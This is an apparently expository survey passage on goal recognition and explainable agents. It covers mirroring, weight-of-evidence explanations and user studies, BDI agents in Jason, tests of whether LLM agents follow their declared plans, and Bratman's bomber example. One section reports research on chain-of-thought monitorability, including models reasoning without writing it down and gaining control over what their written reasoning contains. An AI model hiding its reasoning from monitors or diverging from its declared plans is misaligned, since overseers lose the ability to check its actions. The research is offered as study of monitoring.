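| Mirroring | 41% | 49 | 2,400 s | 10,000 s |
| Mirroring with both 2017 rules | 44% | 30 | 2,300 s | 4,800 s |
| One stored trajectory per goal | 42% | 7 | 100 s | 0.09 s |
| Five stored trajectories | 48% | 7 | 170 s | 0.04 s |
| Fifteen stored trajectories | 50% | 7 | 220 s | 0.04 s |

Tesch and colleagues describe the method as six orders of magnitude faster during observation, but these figures give a factor of between 100,000 and 300,000, which is closer to five orders. The method still cuts the time from hours to a fraction of a second. The differences in accuracy are less certain, because results varied by eight or nine percentage points from map to map.

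Extra trajectories matter most when an agent has several equally good routes. On a map where the agent could pass a central round obstacle on either side, a single stored trajectory gave 66 per cent correct answers. Mirroring gave 77 per cent, because it can replan from whichever side the agent has chosen, while the stored trajectory covers only one. Storing 15 trajectories per goal raised the stored method's accuracy to 85 per cent.

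The method also works in ordinary planning domains, where the distance between two states is the square root of the number of facts on which they differ. With ten stored plans per goal, its accuracy was 49 per cent, about the same as the 48 per cent for mirroring with landmarks. It took 0.04 seconds during observation, compared with 12.5 for mirroring with landmarks, but about 24 seconds beforehand, compared with 5. With one stored plan per goal, its accuracy was only 39 per cent.

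The faster method is less flexible because the observer must know the goals and the agent's possible starting points in advance, and each new one requires more planning. The stored curves only approximate the robot's motion, so when the routes to two goals run close together, a small error can reverse their ranking. A robot that stops to let somebody pass falls behind its stored trajectory, which lowers the score even if the robot never leaves the route. Mirroring would ignore the pause because it counts only distance in these navigation tests.

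## Explaining a recognised goal to a person: the weight-of-evidence study

Mirroring, like most of the methods so far, gives each goal a score. A coastguard officer deciding whether to stop a boat may also want to know which of the boat's actions led to those scores. In *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024) describe a program that answers two questions about a recogniser's output: why this goal, and why not that one? The program needs only the observations, the recogniser's probabilities after each of them, and a planner, so it can work with many recognisers. They tested it with mirroring, which scores a goal by comparing the agent's route with the shortest one.

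### How people explain a guess

Before designing the program, Alshehri and colleagues studied how people explain their guesses about someone's goal. They showed 36 people 18 unfinished games of Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, including some in which the player wasted moves or got stuck. A third of the participants explained why they thought a goal was the most likely, a third explained why they had rejected the other goals, and a third did both. This produced 828 usable explanations. The researchers added 132 passages in which expert commentators on professional matches of StarCraft, a strategy game, predicted what a player was trying to do.

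People mostly talked about objects and their positions. They talked less often about the player's future moves, and less often still about what the researchers call an *observational marker*, the observed fact that most influenced the guess. For example, one participant noticed that the player had moved above a box and inferred that it would push the box down to goal 2. The Sokoban participants also cited moves that counted against a goal. When asked both "why" and "why not", they tended to answer the first with evidence for the likely goal and the second with evidence against the others.

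The program therefore answers each question by selecting an observation. It doesn't describe what the agent will do next, although people mentioned this more often than they mentioned observational markers.

### Weighing one observation

*Weight of evidence* measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, had already used it to explain the output of machine-learning classifiers. For an observation *o* and two goals G and G′, it is

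weight = log [P(*o* | G) / P(*o* | G′)].

If a fever is twice as likely in someone with flu as in someone without it, a fever has a weight of log 2, or 0.69, in favour of flu. A weight of zero means the observation doesn't help to choose between the hypotheses, and a negative weight means it favours the rival hypothesis. If each weight takes the earlier observations into account, the weights add up to the total change in the logarithm of the odds.

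In Alshehri and colleagues' example, an agent crosses a grid towards one of three places, here called A, B and C. Its first four moves are to the right and fit a shortest route to any of them, so they have no weight. The fifth move, also to the right, takes the agent past the turning for A. The recogniser now gives B and C a probability of 0.36 each and A 0.27. The weight of this move for B over A is log(0.36/0.27), or 0.29 (the paper prints 0.28). The agent moves right twice more, then up on its eighth move, which fits B but not C.

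| Move | Own weight, B over A | Running total, B over A | Own weight, B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5: right | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 6: right | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 7: right | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 8: up | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.18 |

These figures fit a route to A that grows from 6 steps to 8, 10, 12 and then 14. Each move adds two steps, but later moves have less weight because mirroring divides one route length by another. Mirroring's percentages are not true probabilities, so the weights are only approximate.

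### Choosing what to tell the user

To answer "why B?", the program picks the observation with the highest value, and to answer "why not A?", the one with the lowest. This is meant to cite the strongest evidence for B and the strongest evidence against A, but the values are running totals, not the weights of individual observations. Alshehri and colleagues derive their formula by assuming that the goals start out equally probable, which is true before move 5 but not before the later moves.

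In the example, the program's answers are still sensible. The agent is going to B "because the agent has moved up from cell 26 to cell 17", which is the move that separates B from C. It isn't going to A because it moved right at the turning, which is the strongest evidence against A. However, the program chose the move up because it came last, and the move right because it came first among the moves with any weight. Suppose three observations had weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1. The running totals would be 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8, so the program would answer "why" with the third observation and "why not" with the first, and never mention the decisive second one.

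For "why not" questions, the program also gives an action the agent would have taken if it had wanted the other goal. It goes back to the moment before the chosen observation, has a planner find a route to the rejected goal, and reports the first step. For A, the answer is that the agent would have moved up at cell 23. This planning takes most of the program's running time, but on eight standard domains the explanations added at most 45 per cent to recognition time, and usually about 12 per cent or less.

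In a later paper, *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition*, Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025) write that the lowest value is not necessarily the best evidence against a goal, and use the largest drop instead. They still use the highest running total as evidence for a goal. In their example, a car drives past the turning for a petrol station, and the total for the supermarket rises by 0.25 and then by 0.13. The program cites the second observation because the total is highest there.

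### Three experiments with people

The first experiment tested whether the program chose the same observations as people. Three graduate students watched 15 Sokoban clips, saw which goals mirroring had predicted and rejected, and marked the one or two most important moves for answering "why" and "why not". The program's choice fully matched the majority's in 11 of the 15 clips for "why" and 14 for "why not". Its alternative action matched all three students' suggestions in 11 clips.

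When the students disagreed with the program, they had often chosen the same move for both questions. In one clip, they chose an early move that took the player away from the rejected goals, while the program's answer to "why" was the latest move. The researchers suggest that the students confused the two questions. The running totals could also explain the disagreement, since the program's full ranking for "why" in this clip runs exactly from the latest move to the earliest. The students later preferred the program's answers in the clips where they had disagreed with it, but there were only three students, and the study did not compare the program with a rule that always names the latest move.

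In the second experiment, 65 people recruited online watched six Sokoban clips, saw the recogniser's output and predicted the player's goal. The 32 who also saw explanations predicted better than the 33 who didn't (p = 0.03), and rated the recogniser as more reliable (p = 0.03) and safer (p = 0.02).

The two groups did not differ significantly in how confident they were in the recogniser (p = 0.10) or how predictable they found it (p = 0.18). Alshehri and colleagues call these results "marginally significant" and accept the hypothesis that better understanding increases trust. In the conference version, *Explainable Goal Recognition* (2023), Alshehri, Miller and Vered had reported similar values as "no difference". The experiment varied only whether people saw explanations, so it can't show that understanding increases trust. Because the comparison group received no explanation, a simpler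 explanation might have worked just as well.

The third experiment is the most informative. In it, 280 people looked at eight maps of vessels at sea. They rated how likely each vessel was to be heading for each of three ports, and whether the coastguard should intercept it for illegal fishing. There were four groups:

- 70 people had no help.
- 69 saw the recogniser's output.
- 72 saw the output and the key observations.
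- 69 saw all of this and the alternative actions.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a person's probabilities and the truth. On the question of ports, people who saw only the recogniser's output did worse than people with no help (p = 0.002). The clearest benefit of the full explanations was to offset this harm. People who saw them did better than people who saw only the output (p < 0.001), but their advantage over people with no help was not significant (p = 0.1).

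The alternative actions seem to have mattered most. Key observations on their own made people more likely to make mistakes when the recogniser was wrong (p = 0.02), and adding the alternative actions made these mistakes less likely (p = 0.03). The full explanations also made people less likely to make mistakes when the recogniser was right, and increased all four ratings of trust. Key observations alone didn't increase any of these ratings. People were about equally satisfied with both kinds of explanation.

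None of this made any difference to how accurately people decided whether to send the coastguard (p = 0.98) or to how they relied on the recogniser. Alshehri and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too demanding, since people had to combine evidence about prohibited areas, surveillance areas and lost signals. Both groups given explanations also took longer than the other two, although the researchers had expected them to be faster.

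### When the recogniser is wrong

An explanation can do harm if it makes a wrong prediction more convincing. In *Generating Impact and Critique Explanations of Predictions made by a Goal Recognizer*, Da Silva Ferreira, Zukerman and colleagues (2025) tested explanations that openly give reasons to doubt the prediction. Their program scores each observation by how much it changed a goal's probability and gives older observations less weight, which avoids the problem with running totals. It then uses the planning domain to look for observations that don't fit the prediction. For instance, it may point out that a planetary rover has just driven towards a place that the predicted mission doesn't require.

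The 141 participants rated the likelihood of six missions from 1 to 7. Among those who saw only critical explanations, the average rating of the correct missions rose from 5.1 to 5.6 when the recogniser was right. When both of its top predictions were wrong, the average stayed at 4.2, even though the explanation had identified the flaws. People who compared the two types of explanation still preferred the critical ones on almost every measure, so liking an explanation is poor evidence that it helps people find the goal.

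In their 2025 experiment with 275 people, Alshehri and colleagues showed some participants only the evidence for and against each goal, without the recogniser's prediction. On the question of ports, this made them less likely to repeat the recogniser's errors, but more likely to answer incorrectly when it was right. Compared with people who saw the predicted goal and an explanation without probabilities, these participants were more accurate in three scenarios and less accurate in the other three.

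### The observer's reasons and the agent's

Alshehri and colleagues base their work on the psychologist Bertram Malle's theory that people explain deliberate acts by the agent's beliefs, desires and values. But the program's explanations cite only moves and goals, so they justify an inference about the agent without explaining what the agent did. For example, "because the agent has moved up" is a reason for an observer to believe that the agent is going to B, but it doesn't explain why the agent moved up. The agent might have done so because it wants to reach B and believes this is the way.

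The alternative actions come closer to explaining the agent, because "it would have moved up at cell 23 if the goal was A" is a claim about how the agent chooses. The claim is reliable only if the agent chooses as the planner does. An agent that doesn't know about the turning, or avoids it because the floor is wet, could pass it and still be heading for A. Masters and Vered found that recognisers mostly assume the agent and the observer share a model of the world, and usually judge the agent's efficiency by the observer's costs. If the assumption is right, the move that convinces the observer is also one the agent had good reason to make.

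People don't always assume that an agent's state of mind matches their own. In the study of human explanations, when a plan failed or wasted effort, people often contrasted what they thought should happen with what the player was likely to do. For simplicity, Alshehri and colleagues left this contrast out of the program and treated the agent's state of mind as identical to the observer's.

The difference matters in the fishing example, where a vessel may lose its signal because of bad weather or because the crew has switched it off. If bad weather caused the loss, "the signal disappeared near a prohibited area" can still accurately explain why the recogniser flagged the crew as suspicious. But an officer who reads it as an explanation of what the crew was doing could stop an innocent vessel.

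Because the explanations rely on mirroring, they also cannot separate a goal from its unavoidable side effects. If someone asked why the cook wants only the spaghetti and not the steam as well, the program could not cite any evidence, because every observation would have a weight of zero.

Explaining an agent's own behaviour requires information about its internal state. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a robot that explains a surprising trip to the dishwasher by citing its belief that the door is closed and its intention to open it. Even with such information, people can misunderstand the agent. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people used explanations of a trained agent's decisions to choose its goal from four options. One type of explanation led them to consistently pick the same wrong goal,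 apparently because they expected different features of the situation to matter for that goal.

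## Agents whose plans can be read directly

The robot that explained its trip to the dishwasher could cite a belief and an intention because its program stores both. It is a *BDI agent*, one programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. This design draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention. An observer with access to such a program can look up the agent's goal, plan and current step instead of weighing candidate goals against each other.

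### A robot that fetches beer

*A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from the textbook on Jason, a programming language for BDI agents. In the example, a household robot brings its owner beer, orders more when the fridge is empty, and refuses when the owner has had too many that day.

The robot's *beliefs* are facts in a database, such as "there is beer in the fridge" and "the daily limit is 10". Its plan library gives each plan a goal that triggers it, a condition and a list of steps. Put into plain English, two of the plans look like this:

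```
goal:       the owner has a beer
condition:  there is beer in the fridge, and the owner has not had too many
steps:      achieve "the robot is at the fridge"
            open the fridge; take a beer; close the fridge
            achieve "the robot is at the owner"
            hand over the beer
            record that the owner has had another beer

if the goal "the owner has a beer" fails
condition:  the owner has had too many
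steps:      tell the owner about the limit
```

An *intention* in Jason is a stack of partly executed plans. A step such as "achieve 'the robot is at the fridge'" is a goal in its own right, so Jason finds a plan for it and puts that plan on top of the stack. The beer plan waits underneath until the top one is finished. A normal run goes as follows:

1. A message from the owner asks for a beer, and Jason creates the goal "the owner has a beer".
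2. Jason looks for plans with this goal as their trigger and checks their conditions against the robot's beliefs. There is beer in the fridge and the owner hasn't had too many, so it selects the plan for bringing a beer.
3. It creates an intention containing this plan.
4. The first step is a goal, so a plan for moving goes on top of the stack, and the robot drives to the fridge.
5. The moving plan ends and comes off the stack. The robot opens the fridge, takes a beer and carries on down the list.
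6. When no steps are left, Jason removes the intention and marks the goal as achieved.

Jason has no separate store of desires, the "D" in BDI. Every desire immediately becomes a goal that the agent tries to achieve.

### Answering "why?" from the log

Yan and colleagues' program records each of these events with the number of the intention it belongs to. To explain an event, it finds the most recent earlier goal in the log with the same number. For example, it explains that the robot drove towards the fridge because it had the goal of being at the fridge, and that it had this goal because it had the goal of getting the owner a beer.

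The rule fails, if applied literally, on one of Yan and colleagues' own examples. They say the robot takes a beer because of the goal "the owner has a beer". But the most recent goal before that action is being at the fridge, which the robot has already achieved. The rule would have to skip achieved goals.

A second set of rules uses the general vocabulary of BDI agents instead of Jason's. An intention explains an action, and a goal explains an intention. Suppose the robot refuses to bring a beer and sends the owner a message about the limit. The log shows that the robot adopted the goal, found no applicable plan, and created an intention to deal with the failure. When the user asks why the robot sent the message, the program gives only that intention and the name of its plan, "p__3". The user has to look in the plan's condition to find the deciding belief, that the owner has had too many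 beers.

Reading the log can correct a mistake that an outside observer would probably make. Yan and colleagues deliberately deleted the line that updates the robot's beliefs after a delivery from the supermarket. The robot then ordered five more beers although five had just arrived. Someone watching might infer that it wanted to stock up. The log shows that its goal was still to get the owner a beer, and that it chose the ordering plan because it believed the fridge was empty.

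The log also separates the goal from its side effects, which the planner-based methods could not do. Every delivery leaves the fridge emptier, but the log lists only "the owner has a beer" as a goal. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues' complaint is therefore weaker here, at least if a commitment stored in a program counts as an intention.

The log describes what the program does, which may not be what its author meant. The robot tells its owner that it may not give them more than 10 beers a day. But the rule behind this message checks whether *more* than 10 beers have already been delivered, so the robot would bring an eleventh before refusing. The log's wording can also mislead. In the detailed record of a refusal, the last entry gives "the goal is achieved" as the reason for removing the beer goal, although the owner has no beer. Jason marks a goal as achieved when a plan for it runs to the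 end, and here that plan was the refusal.

### Three levels of explanation

Yan and colleagues propose three levels of explanation, each built from the one below, because a programmer looking for a bug and an owner waiting for a beer need different answers.

| Level | Intended reader | A refusal at this level | Built? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | programmers | 12 entries, including the start of each reasoning cycle and the text of the plan | yes |
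| Design | software designers | goal adopted, no applicable plan, new intention to handle the failure, message sent | yes |
| Domain | owners and other users | request received, daily limit reached, beer refused | no |

The program translates the implementation log into design-level events by looking for patterns. For example, if the log contains "plan selected" and then "intention created", the design level shows a single event, "new intention".

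Most people would want the domain level, which is harder to build because it depends on what the robot is for. Someone has to list the events that matter to the owner, state which of them explain which, and match each to a pattern at the design level. Yan and colleagues sketch this for the beer robot, but their tool doesn't include it. In a 2026 summary under the same title, Yan, Burattini and colleagues still leave it to future work. They had not tested the tool with users when they published the full paper.

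The tool also can't explain causes outside the agent. In another test, the researchers removed the step that opens the fridge. The log showed that taking the beer had failed, but not that the door was shut. Users can't ask why the robot *didn't* do something, either.

### Why the coffee was bad

An agent often has to choose between several workable plans, and its beliefs and goals alone may not explain the choice. *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2021) adds what Malle calls *valuings*, which express a positive or negative attitude to an action or its outcome. In the paper's example, Jo, an academic visiting another university, can get coffee in three places.

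| Source | Condition | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | a staff card is available | bad | free |
| Ann's office | Ann is in | good | free |
| Shop | Jo has money | very good | high |

Jo cares most about having real coffee, and less about saving money and not walking far. Suppose Jo goes to the shop when Ann is out and a staff card is available. The program assembles its answer to "why did you go to the shop?" from three parts:

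1. The condition of the chosen option: Jo had money.
2. The failed conditions of other options: Ann was not in her office.
3. A preference over any option that was available but not chosen: Jo prefers the shop's coffee to the kitchen's.

If no staff card had been available, Jo would have taken the same walk to the shop, but there would have been no third part, and the second part would have included the missing card. An observer who saw only the walk couldn't tell the two cases apart.

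The full method can add three more kinds of reason: the desire the action served, a *link* to a later action (as in "I needed to pay in order to get the coffee"), and an earlier failure. For example, if Jo sets out for Ann's office to get coffee but Ann leaves before Jo gets there, the explanation for going to the shop includes that failed attempt.

The preference is a true explanation only if the program chooses by preference. An agent that always tries its plans in a fixed order might go to the shop because the shop comes first on the list. A later version, in Winikoff (2026), *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, labels choices made in a fixed order separately and leaves preferences out of the explanations for those choices.

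### What people made of the explanations

In Winikoff and colleagues' first evaluation, 109 people recruited online read about the coffee scenario and ranked five explanations of the agent's behavior. They ranked two highest, one that combined beliefs with valuings and one that made a specific comparison, such as "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop". An explanation that gave only the goal and the enabling belief, as an earlier method did, ranked lower.

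The second evaluation used a phone assistant that unexpectedly buys its user a bus ticket home. People again ranked five explanations, this time containing different combinations of valuings, beliefs, desires and links. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, estimated how much each of these elements changed the odds that people would prefer an explanation.

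| Part of the explanation | Change in the odds |
|---|---|
| Valuings | +1,002% |
| Beliefs | +127% |
| Desires | +72% |
| Links | −69% |

Including valuings multiplied the odds by about 11. The favourite explanation had valuings and beliefs but no desires or links. The result for links is weak because only one of the five explanations had any, and it was also the longest. The rankings also measure what people like to read, and the experiments with critical explanations showed that this can differ from what helps them.

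In a 2026 study, Winikoff also introduced shorter answers to questions of the form "why did you do this instead of that?". Suppose the agent fetches its own staff card and gets coffee from the kitchen. A full explanation for fetching the card has six parts, including Ann's absence and a preference for kitchen coffee over the shop's. Only two parts are relevant to why the agent fetched its own card instead of borrowing a colleague's. It had a card, and it preferred using its own.

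Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, one saw the shorter answers and one saw none. The shorter answers led to more trust than the full ones. On a five-point scale, the medians were 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the machine had done the right thing than people who saw no explanation.

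An accurate account of an agent's reasons doesn't necessarily reassure people. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complicated. But the shorter ones depend on guessing which alternative the person has in mind. One explained why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, and so left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. Most people who had not thought of tossing would presumably have found that fact more useful.

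### What guarantees that the agent follows the plan

All of these explanations assume that the plan in the log is the one the agent is following. This is true by design in Jason, because the interpreter, the program that runs the agent, takes the next action from an intention's stack. The record of the intention therefore also shows where the action came from. The plan may still fail, and the beliefs behind it may be false.

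The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to every explanation of the agent. *AgentSpeaX*, a paper on explaining such agents, criticizes some methods for using additional mechanisms that run alongside the agent instead of working directly from its execution. These mechanisms could give a reason that played no part in the agent's choice.

Yan and colleagues suggest in their 2026 summary that their levels could also apply to agents based on language models. The event "new intention" would then need a different definition. In Jason, it means that the interpreter has put a plan on the stack. A language-model agent can write out a plan in clear English, but in the simplest designs the plan is only more text that the model reads before picking its next action.

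In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested how often such agents keep to their plans. They had three freely available models write a plan for each task and then act one step at a time with the plan in view. A program counted a plan as kept if the agent carried out every checkable step in order, even if it took other actions in between. The table gives the range across the three models.

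| Test | All plans | Shortest plans | Plans of more than ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 22–27% | 53–92% | 0% |
| Recorded web tasks (Mind2Web) | 28–45% | 62–73% | 4–11% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench) | 12–25% | 33–48% | 0–4% |
| Live web tasks (WebArena) | 42–68% | 66–85% | 5–33% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 per cent for three of the tests, which leaves out the worst and best results. Some figures for the longest plans come from very few runs.

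Agents would follow long plans in full less often even if they were equally reliable at every step. An agent that carries out each step as planned nine times in ten would follow all of a four-step plan 66 per cent of the time and all of a ten-step plan 35 per cent. An agent would also fail the test if it planned to look in the drawer and then the cupboard but saw the keys on the table and picked them up, even though its goal had not changed. These figures show that the plan is a poor guide to the agent's later actions, but they are not error rates for inferring its goal from the plan.

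Oota and colleagues also tried making the plan binding by having an ordinary program run the steps according to the type of plan the model had chosen, somewhat as Jason's interpreter does. Success rose from 48 to 92 per cent on the household tasks and from 36 to 44 per cent on the software tasks. Some of the gain on household tasks may have come from extra attempts, because the best type of plan for those tasks involved carrying out several candidate plans and keeping the best result. The program also controls only the order of the steps, and the model still decides what to do within each one.

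A written plan influences the agent even when nothing enforces it. Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs by programming agents that had been given a plan to follow. A standard plan improved their results, and periodic reminders reduced plan violations. A poor plan led to worse results than no plan, which would be unlikely if the agents ignored it. Agents without a plan fell back on routines from their training, which were often incomplete or applied inconsistently. An observer can therefore treat a language model's plan as evidence about what it will do, like any other observation, but not as a direct record of an intention in Jason's sense.

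### Reasoning that is not written down

Many language models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that checking this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking a model's actions and outputs alone. But a model may do some of its reasoning without writing it down, so the text can leave out part of what led to the action.

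Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how the training and design of OpenAI's models affect how well their chains of thought can be monitored. They measured how well a model reasons without a written chain of thought and how far it can control what the chain of thought contains. Reasoning without a chain of thought improved as the underlying model's *perplexity* fell, meaning it predicted text better, and with some changes to the model's architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

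Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. They acknowledge that their two measures are imperfect. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, so the results show a growing opportunity for hidden plans, not how often models have them. Other evidence supports their conclusion. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further data linking low perplexity to unwritten reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the models it tests before release.

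Training can also make a model's written reasoning more useful to a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries information about its output. The method helped in all three models tested whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor, for instance because training had compressed it. It also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models whose reasoning had not been damaged. However, the method rewards text that predicts the output, and text can do that without containing every step that produced the output. In Jason, by contrast, the robot won't take a step that has been deleted from the stack.

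## Two bombers with one plan: why a plan does not settle an intention

A Jason agent's log marks which outcome is the goal, but the plans of humans and most other agents do not. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the book that inspired BDI agents, contains the standard example of the problem this creates.

Two pilots each want to help win a war against the same enemy by dropping bombs. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, because killing the children will terrify the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, and knows that his bombs will also kill the children in the school next door. He has worried about this a lot but concluded that destroying the plant matters more. Terror Bomber intends to kill the children as a means of weakening the enemy, but in Bratman's view Strategic Bomber only expects to kill them.

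Bratman gives the pilots different targets, but an observer would find it harder to tell their intentions apart if the raids were identical. Suppose, as Di Nucci does in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, that nobody can destroy the plant without killing the children, or kill the children without destroying the plant. Both pilots could then fly the same route and drop the same bombs on the same spot. If a plan is just a set of actions that leads to a goal, they have the same plan.

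They also have the same final goal. A recogniser that returned "weaken the enemy" would be right about both pilots but would miss the difference in their means. It could detect that difference only if its candidate goals included some like "the children are dead" and "the plant is destroyed".

Philosophers mostly use the case to debate the doctrine of double effect, which holds that people may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause it as a means. In a passage reprinted in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, Bratman writes that he is mainly interested in the everyday psychology behind the doctrine. He doesn't deny that Strategic Bomber kills the children *intentionally*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes an intention to do something in the future, the intention with which someone acts, and doing something intentionally.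 Both pilots may kill the children intentionally even though only one of them sets out to kill them.

### What an intention does

For Bratman, an intention is part of a larger plan that is usually incomplete. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, by Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, restates the three roles he gives intention in an agent's thinking. An intention gives the agent further problems to solve, rules out conflicting options, and guides the agent's efforts, so that the agent tracks success and tries again after a failure. Each role provides a test of whether a pilot intends the children's deaths. The situations in this table are invented.

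| Role of an intention | Terror Bomber | Strategic Bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Sets further problems | has to find out when the school is full | has no need of the school timetable |
| Rules out conflicting options | rejects a leaflet drop that would warn the town | can agree to the leaflets if the plant stays where it is |
| Guides effort | changes course if the children move to a shelter | flies on to the plant |

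Strategic Bomber fails all three tests for intending the children's deaths, though he would pass similar tests for intending to destroy the plant. But an observer can apply the tests only if something happens besides the raid itself, such as the pilot doing research beforehand, another option coming up or circumstances changing on the way. Otherwise, the observer can't tell the two pilots apart.

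### Intention as a goal that persists

Philip Cohen, who had earlier studied how computers could recognise a speaker's plan, and Hector Levesque gave a formal analysis of Bratman's three roles in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). Their central notion is a *persistent goal*. As Creel and colleagues set it out, an agent has a persistent goal *p* if three conditions hold:

1. In every future that the agent has chosen to pursue, *p* becomes true later.
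2. The agent believes that *p* is not true yet.
3. The agent will not give up this choice before coming to believe either that *p* is true or that it never will be.

An intention to bring about *p* is then a persistent goal of having made *p* true after believing that one was about to do so.

The first two conditions don't distinguish the pilots. In this logic, agents can choose only among futures they consider possible. Strategic Bomber believes the children die in every future in which he destroys the plant, so by choosing to destroy the plant he also chooses their deaths.

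Only the third condition can distinguish the pilots. Suppose Strategic Bomber hears that the town has installed a siren, which may or may not get the children to safety. The children now survive in some of the futures in which he destroys the plant, and he is content with those futures. He has therefore stopped choosing the deaths, although he believes neither that the children are dead nor that they are sure to survive. Terror Bomber would still choose the deaths after hearing about the siren.

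If there is no siren, however, the definition counts the children's deaths as one of Strategic Bomber's persistent goals. He expects the deaths from take-off until the bombs land, so his choice lasts until he believes the children are dead. That meets the third condition, which concerns only what actually happens. Creel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the side-effect problem remains both in Cohen and Levesque's theory and in their own revision of it. To exclude the deaths, the definition would have to consider what the pilot would do if his beliefs changed.

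The revision by Creel and colleagues responds to other faults, which the computer scientist Munindar Singh had pointed out in 1992. In the original theory, nobody can intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because an agent can't have the goal of having done what it has just done. A lumberjack could intend the first chop at a tree but not the second. The revision solves this by attaching an expected outcome to every intended action, so the second chop is for a deeper cut. This also helps separate the two bombers' intentions, which are the same in the original theory because the intention to drop the bombs includes no outcome. In the revision, Terror Bomber can intend to drop the bombs to spread terror, and Strategic Bomber can intend to drop them to destroy the plant.

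### A recipe and a state of mind

Martha Pollack's *A Model of Plan Inference* (1986) follows Bratman in giving "plan" two meanings. It can mean a recipe, a structure of actions that would achieve a result in the right circumstances, which is what a planner computes. It can also mean a state of mind, made up of the beliefs and intentions of the agent who has the plan. Pollack argues that an observer should look for the state of mind, because the agent may be wrong about what the actions will achieve.

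She lists six conditions for having a plan, none of which requires the plan to work. The agent must believe that it can carry out each action, that the actions together will achieve the goal, and that each action plays a role in achieving it. The agent must also intend to carry out each action, intend the actions as a way of achieving the goal, and intend each one to play its role.

In one of Pollack's examples, a computer user wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file and asks how to set the file's permissions so that only faculty members can read it. But Tom is the system manager, and file permissions don't apply to him. An observer that considered only working recipes would find no plan connecting the request to the goal. Ramírez and Geffner's formula has the same problem with the agent that wasted its key in the maze.

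A person would easily understand the request. The user wrongly believes that the setting will keep Tom out, so a helpful answer gives the command but adds that the setting won't stop Tom. Pollack's program, SPIRIT, can attribute to the user a belief that it does not hold itself, whereas earlier systems used a single set of facts about actions for both the user and the observer. The best answer also depends on the type of mistake. If the setting didn't exist, the program could suggest moving the file to a password-protected directory.

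Some requests make no sense even when the observer allows for mistakes. If someone who wants to talk to Kathy asks for the hospital's number, they may not know that she has gone home. But if they ask how to stand on their head, the observer can't find any plausible belief that connects the request with the goal.

In Pollack's terms, the bombers share a recipe but have different plans. Both pilots may believe that dropping the bombs will destroy the plant and kill the children. Terror Bomber intends to drop the bombs in order to kill the children, and to kill the children in order to terrify the population. Strategic Bomber intends to drop them in order to destroy the plant. If the pilots have the same beliefs, their plans differ only in their intentions, which a list of actions doesn't include.

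### A day raid and a night raid

Ramírez and Geffner's cost-difference formula shows how much a recogniser could learn from the raid. In this example, the candidate goals are "the children are dead" and "the plant is destroyed", with equal priors and *b* = 1, and the observer sees a pilot fly the raid by day.

If the day raid is the only way to achieve either outcome, the cost of achieving either one without the raid is infinite. The likelihood of the observation is therefore 1 for both goals, and each keeps its prior of 50 per cent. Unequal priors would also stay unchanged, so even after seeing the whole plan, the observer has learnt nothing about which outcome the pilot was pursuing.

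Now suppose the pilot could also have bombed the plant at night, when the school is empty, at the same cost. For the plant, the day raid and the night raid are equally good, so D is 0 and the likelihood is 0.5. For the children's deaths there is still no alternative to the day raid, so the likelihood stays at 1. The posterior for the deaths is

1 / (1 + 0.5) = 2/3.

The pilot has acted exactly as before. The new evidence is that the pilot did not take another available option, and the strength of that evidence depends on what the pilot would have had to give up to take it.

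| Night raid | Likelihood of the day raid if the goal is the plant | Posterior for killing the children |
|---|---|---|
| Not available | 1 | 50% |
| Costs 3 more than the day raid | 0.95 | 51% |
| Costs the same | 0.50 | 67% |
| Costs 3 less | 0.05 | 95% |

These costs represent things like fuel and danger, but they can also include a pilot's moral concerns. Bratman's Strategic Bomber worries about the children. If he would accept 3 extra units of cost to spare them, the day raid has a cost 3 units higher for him than an otherwise equal night raid, and choosing it raises the posterior probability that killing the children is his goal to 95 per cent. An observer who left the deaths out of the costs would underestimate the strength of this evidence.

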